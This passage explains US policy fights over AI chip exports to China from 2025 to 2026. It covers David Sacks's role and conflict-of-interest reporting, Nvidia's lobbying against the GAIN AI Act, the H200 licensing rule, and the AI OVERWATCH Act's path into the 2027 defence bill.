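In autumn 2025 the public quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic was mostly about regulation, though they also argued about chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that in October Sacks criticised the company's calls for more AI rules, and that Amodei replied that Sacks was making "inaccurate claims." Amodei stressed how much he agreed with the administration, including on its executive orders to make American AI more competitive.

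Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei became blunter about chips after the administration moved to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In January 2026 he said the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). That September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic quit the technology trade association ITI because the group was trying to have three later export-control bills removed from the next defence bill.

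### Sacks's investments and his ties to Nvidia

Sacks was an unpaid "special government employee," which allowed him to keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded. The law limits such employees to 130 working days a year. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded the limit, according to *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz.

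The most detailed criticism came on 30 November in The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The reporters counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classed 438 of those as software or hardware companies, even though the companies promoted themselves as AI businesses or sold AI products. The filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes in AI and crypto companies, or say when he sold the assets he had promised to sell. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether he had profited from his government job.

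The Times also described a close relationship between Sacks and Huang. The two had not met before Sacks joined the administration, but by the spring of 2025 they were allies, and Sacks was repeating Huang's arguments in White House meetings. In May he helped strike a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the deal. In July Sacks and Huang went to see Trump together, and before the meeting ended Trump had cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China.

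Sacks denied any conflict of interest. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that he had formed his views by talking to many people besides Huang and that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirati deal. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign chip sales was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. After publication Sacks wrote on X that he and his team had "debunked in detail" the paper's accusations, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*. On his podcast he said that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars to take the job, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers.

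Those waivers let him work on AI policy while keeping most of his portfolio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR they were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. The advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign in *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. Bannon was less interested in the investments and told NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment."

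The Times showed that Sacks had a financial interest in the growth of the AI industry and that Huang had unusual access to him. It did not report that he owned Nvidia shares or had made money from a chip sale. His opposition to the GAIN AI Act is also hard to explain by his investments alone. Many of the AI companies in his portfolio presumably need computing power, so some would have benefited if the bill had helped American startups get chips sooner, as its supporters promised.

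## How was the bill dropped, and what happened to chip exports afterwards?

The House passed its defence bill on 10 September 2025 by 231 votes to 196 without the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The Senate therefore had to pass the measure and get House negotiators to accept it. Sacks first urged Republican senators to take the measure out of their defence bill. Akin reported that the administration thought it would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. The senators kept the measure and passed the bill on 9 October.

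On 19 November Axios reported, citing four unnamed sources, that White House officials were calling important House members, including Steve Scalise, the majority leader, and telling them to oppose the bill. It said Sacks had been "spearheading" the effort and that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which manages the president's dealings with Congress, now backed him. Axios put the bill's chances of getting into the final text at "slim to none."

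Two weeks later, on 3 December, Jensen Huang came to Washington to see Trump and members of Congress. Outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, he told reporters he was in town to "answer questions about AI," according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. That week, two people close to the negotiations said they did not expect the measure to survive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, and it was dropped.

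### Whose lobbying worked?

The FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese technology, was also in the Senate's version only, yet one of Nextgov/FCW's sources was "pretty optimistic and confident" about its chances of getting into the final text. This suggests that the GAIN AI Act failed because of opposition rather than because it wasn't in the House bill.

Sacks led that opposition inside the White House, but he had already failed to persuade the Senate. The bill's prospects looked much worse once the legislative office joined him and officials were calling House leaders, who had far more say over the final text than he did.

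Nvidia ran its own campaign against the bill. Banks said at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, said of Huang on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that "he killed the GAIN Act." Huang's visit on 3 December probably came too late to make much difference, since Axios had described the bill as nearly dead two weeks earlier. But he and Sacks had been allies since the spring, so Nvidia may have influenced the White House's earlier decision to make the calls.

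None of these reports quotes Scalise, Johnson or a negotiator on why the bill was dropped. The accounts of the calls come from unnamed people, and House leaders might have rejected the bill without hearing from the White House. The calls are still the most likely explanation, but it is not possible to say how much Sacks personally influenced the result.

### The H200 decision

Supporters of chip controls were already working on another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, which would have written the existing limits on sales to China into law. Trump loosened those limits first, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The government would take a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, compared with the 15 per cent Nvidia had agreed to pay on the H20. The decision also covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American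 rival AMD.

That same morning, a US attorney in Texas had announced the interception of $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them H200s. Alperovitch called Trump's decision "a disaster" and blamed Huang for persuading the president. He said that China had not even asked for the chips when Trump met Xi. Sacks had also argued for more sales to China, so the decision followed his advice as well as Nvidia's interests.

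The GAIN AI Act would not have stopped Trump from allowing H200 sales, but American orders would have come first.

### What the January 2026 rule required

The Commerce Department put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs US export controls, had until then presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. It would now judge each application on its merits, provided the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The processing limit is more than four times the score of 4,800 at which the Banks-Warren text favoured refusing licences.

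To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States already, and the seller had to show or certify that:

- the exports would not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- making the chips would not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans;
- the total computing power of that chip sent to China and Macau would not exceed half of what American customers had received since its launch;
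- no military, intelligence or weapons user would get the chips or use them remotely;
- the buyer screened its own customers and had physical security in place;
- the Commerce Department had a list of remote users from China, Russia and several other countries;
- any cloud customer would keep models trained on the chips from users not named in the licence, unless the department agreed;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment before it left the country.

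The administration had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, but its own rule also contained protections for American supply. The table compares the rule's protections with those in the bill's September text.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2 September 2025 | Commerce rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal for Americans | Yes, after a public notice of at least 15 business days | No |
| American orders | No backlog for the same or a comparable chip | No delay caused by the export, for any of the seller's advanced chips |
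| Factory capacity | No foreseeable loss of capacity for Americans | No diversion from similar or better chips |
| Limit on quantity | Whatever Americans do not take | Half the computing power that Americans have received from that chip |
| Prices | No better terms for foreign buyers | No condition |
| If the certification is missing | The department must refuse | The department presumes it will refuse |
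| Who can change it | Congress | The Commerce Department |

The January rule covered more American orders than the bill, because a late Blackwell delivery could count against an H200 export even if the two chips were not comparable. But the delay counted only if the export caused it. In the hypothetical case of the Ohio university with 200 overdue chips, the GAIN AI Act would have blocked the whole sale to China. Under the January rule, Nvidia could go ahead with the sale if the university's chips were late for another reason, such as a shortage of a part that the exported chips do not use.

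American buyers also have a much smaller role under the rule than they would have had under the bill. The rule leaves the matter to the seller and the department, so a startup waiting for chips might never learn that a competing shipment was going to China. The department said it would routinely check the certifications.

The cap was generous because it counted every unit delivered to Americans since the chip came out. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) put it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Sales stayed far below the cap, mostly because Beijing restricted purchases. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubted that officials could verify the security conditions, since a buyer can move chips elsewhere once they are inside China. McGuire thought no permissive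 rule could be enforced and wanted a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

The new policy applied only to chips shipped from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so those bound for China had to enter the United States first, where the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration collected the money as a tariff on imports. Khawam reported that critics questioned whether this was legal.

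Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Sacks had made the same argument, but on the day the bureau released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks was now saying China was "rejecting" the chip.

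### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision in December 2025 by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill gave Congress a say over exports, rather than giving American buyers priority as the GAIN AI Act did. It used a procedure that has applied to major arms sales since 1976.

Under the version of 21 January 2026, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before licensing chips such as the H200 for China or another country of concern. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale. The president could veto the resolution, so a president determined to allow the sale would usually succeed. Khawam wrote that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales and that none has stopped a sale.

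Other parts of the bill were stricter. The department would have to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200, including the best Blackwells. It would also have to refuse them for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the lower processing thresholds, so that Nvidia could not design another product to fit just under the main limit. The bill would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI. But it kept the exemption for trusted American firms that was in the November version of the GAIN AI Act.

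Sacks opposed this bill in public. Reuters reported that he reposted a message on X and commented, "Correct." The message claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill and wanted to undermine Trump's authority, and it singled out Amodei for hiring former Biden staff. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China if he wanted, but added, "I advise the opposite."

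At about the same time, around a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the bill within two days of one another. Their posts shared phrases, and two had the same typing error, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) took the similarities as a sign of a coordinated campaign. Several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had organised undisclosed paid political posts. Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions." But Johnston did not identify a funder, there is no direct evidence that anyone paid for these posts, and nothing connects them to Sacks except their timing and the view of the bill they shared with him.

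One of Reuters' sources thought the campaign against the bill had improved its chances. On 21 January the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

### Sacks leaves and the rules tighten

Sacks left his post as adviser on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks would continue to help with Trump's AI policy framework. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council makes recommendations on technology in general and does not decide on export licences.

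Export policy became stricter in the months after he left, although there is no public evidence that his departure was the reason. On 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with an ultimate parent in China, wherever that company was located. The November text of the GAIN AI Act had contained the same test. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said Chinese companies might have been able to buy Blackwells without licences for 18 months, but that officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed. The January rule suggests there was no loophole in the written rules, because it said the department would presume against granting licences for such buyers.

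On 16 November 2026, the department issued a broader, 132-page rule to stop companies based in countries under a US arms embargo from using other people's data centres to train advanced models on American chips. The rule requires exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or continuing sales had 90 days to get the new licences.

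The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia following reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. He returned later that month. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But given the rule's length, officials had probably been writing it for some time before he resigned.

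The administration had thus adopted a small part of the broad licence requirement in the September text of the GAIN AI Act, a requirement the chip industry disliked. The new rule could also help American buyers. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), said that Chinese companies had been getting up to a quarter of their computing power by legally renting Nvidia chips abroad, and that American companies might now take over some of those chips. The rule, as described, does not give American companies priority.

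### The defence bill for 2027

By July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the package of changes that Senate leaders planned to attach to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to an announcement by Senator Jim Banks carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Tech* (2026), a news report posted on Banks's website, said the new version cut the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern from two years to 18 months. It also said the administration had not yet taken a public position on the chip bills. In contrast, Sacks was already openly against the GAIN AI Act by September 2025.

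The package also included the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three bills, which gave them more support in the House than the GAIN AI Act had.

The defence bill then stalled. In July, Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and the war with Iran, and by September the Senate did not expect to take it up until after the November elections. Technology companies used the time to lobby. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that their trade association, ITI, argued the tracking bill would make foreigners trust American products less. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had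 only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only his approval, according to Faisal. The latest version of AI OVERWATCH keeps the 18-month ban and the 30-day review, and also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips overseas. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

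If the ban begins when the defence bill becomes law, it will end around the middle of 2028, more than six months before Trump's term does. The administration could then consider Blackwell sales again, and by that time Nvidia will probably be selling chips at least one generation newer. The ban would change little in the short run, because the January rule already sets a presumption of denial for licences to export chips that powerful, and Nvidia has stopped shipping even its licensed H200s to China.

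The GAIN AI Act is not one of the three bills, and nobody appears to have revived it. The standalone version that Banks and Warren introduced in November 2025 will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. As of 4 December 2026, the final text of the defence bill had not been published, and neither chamber had voted on it.
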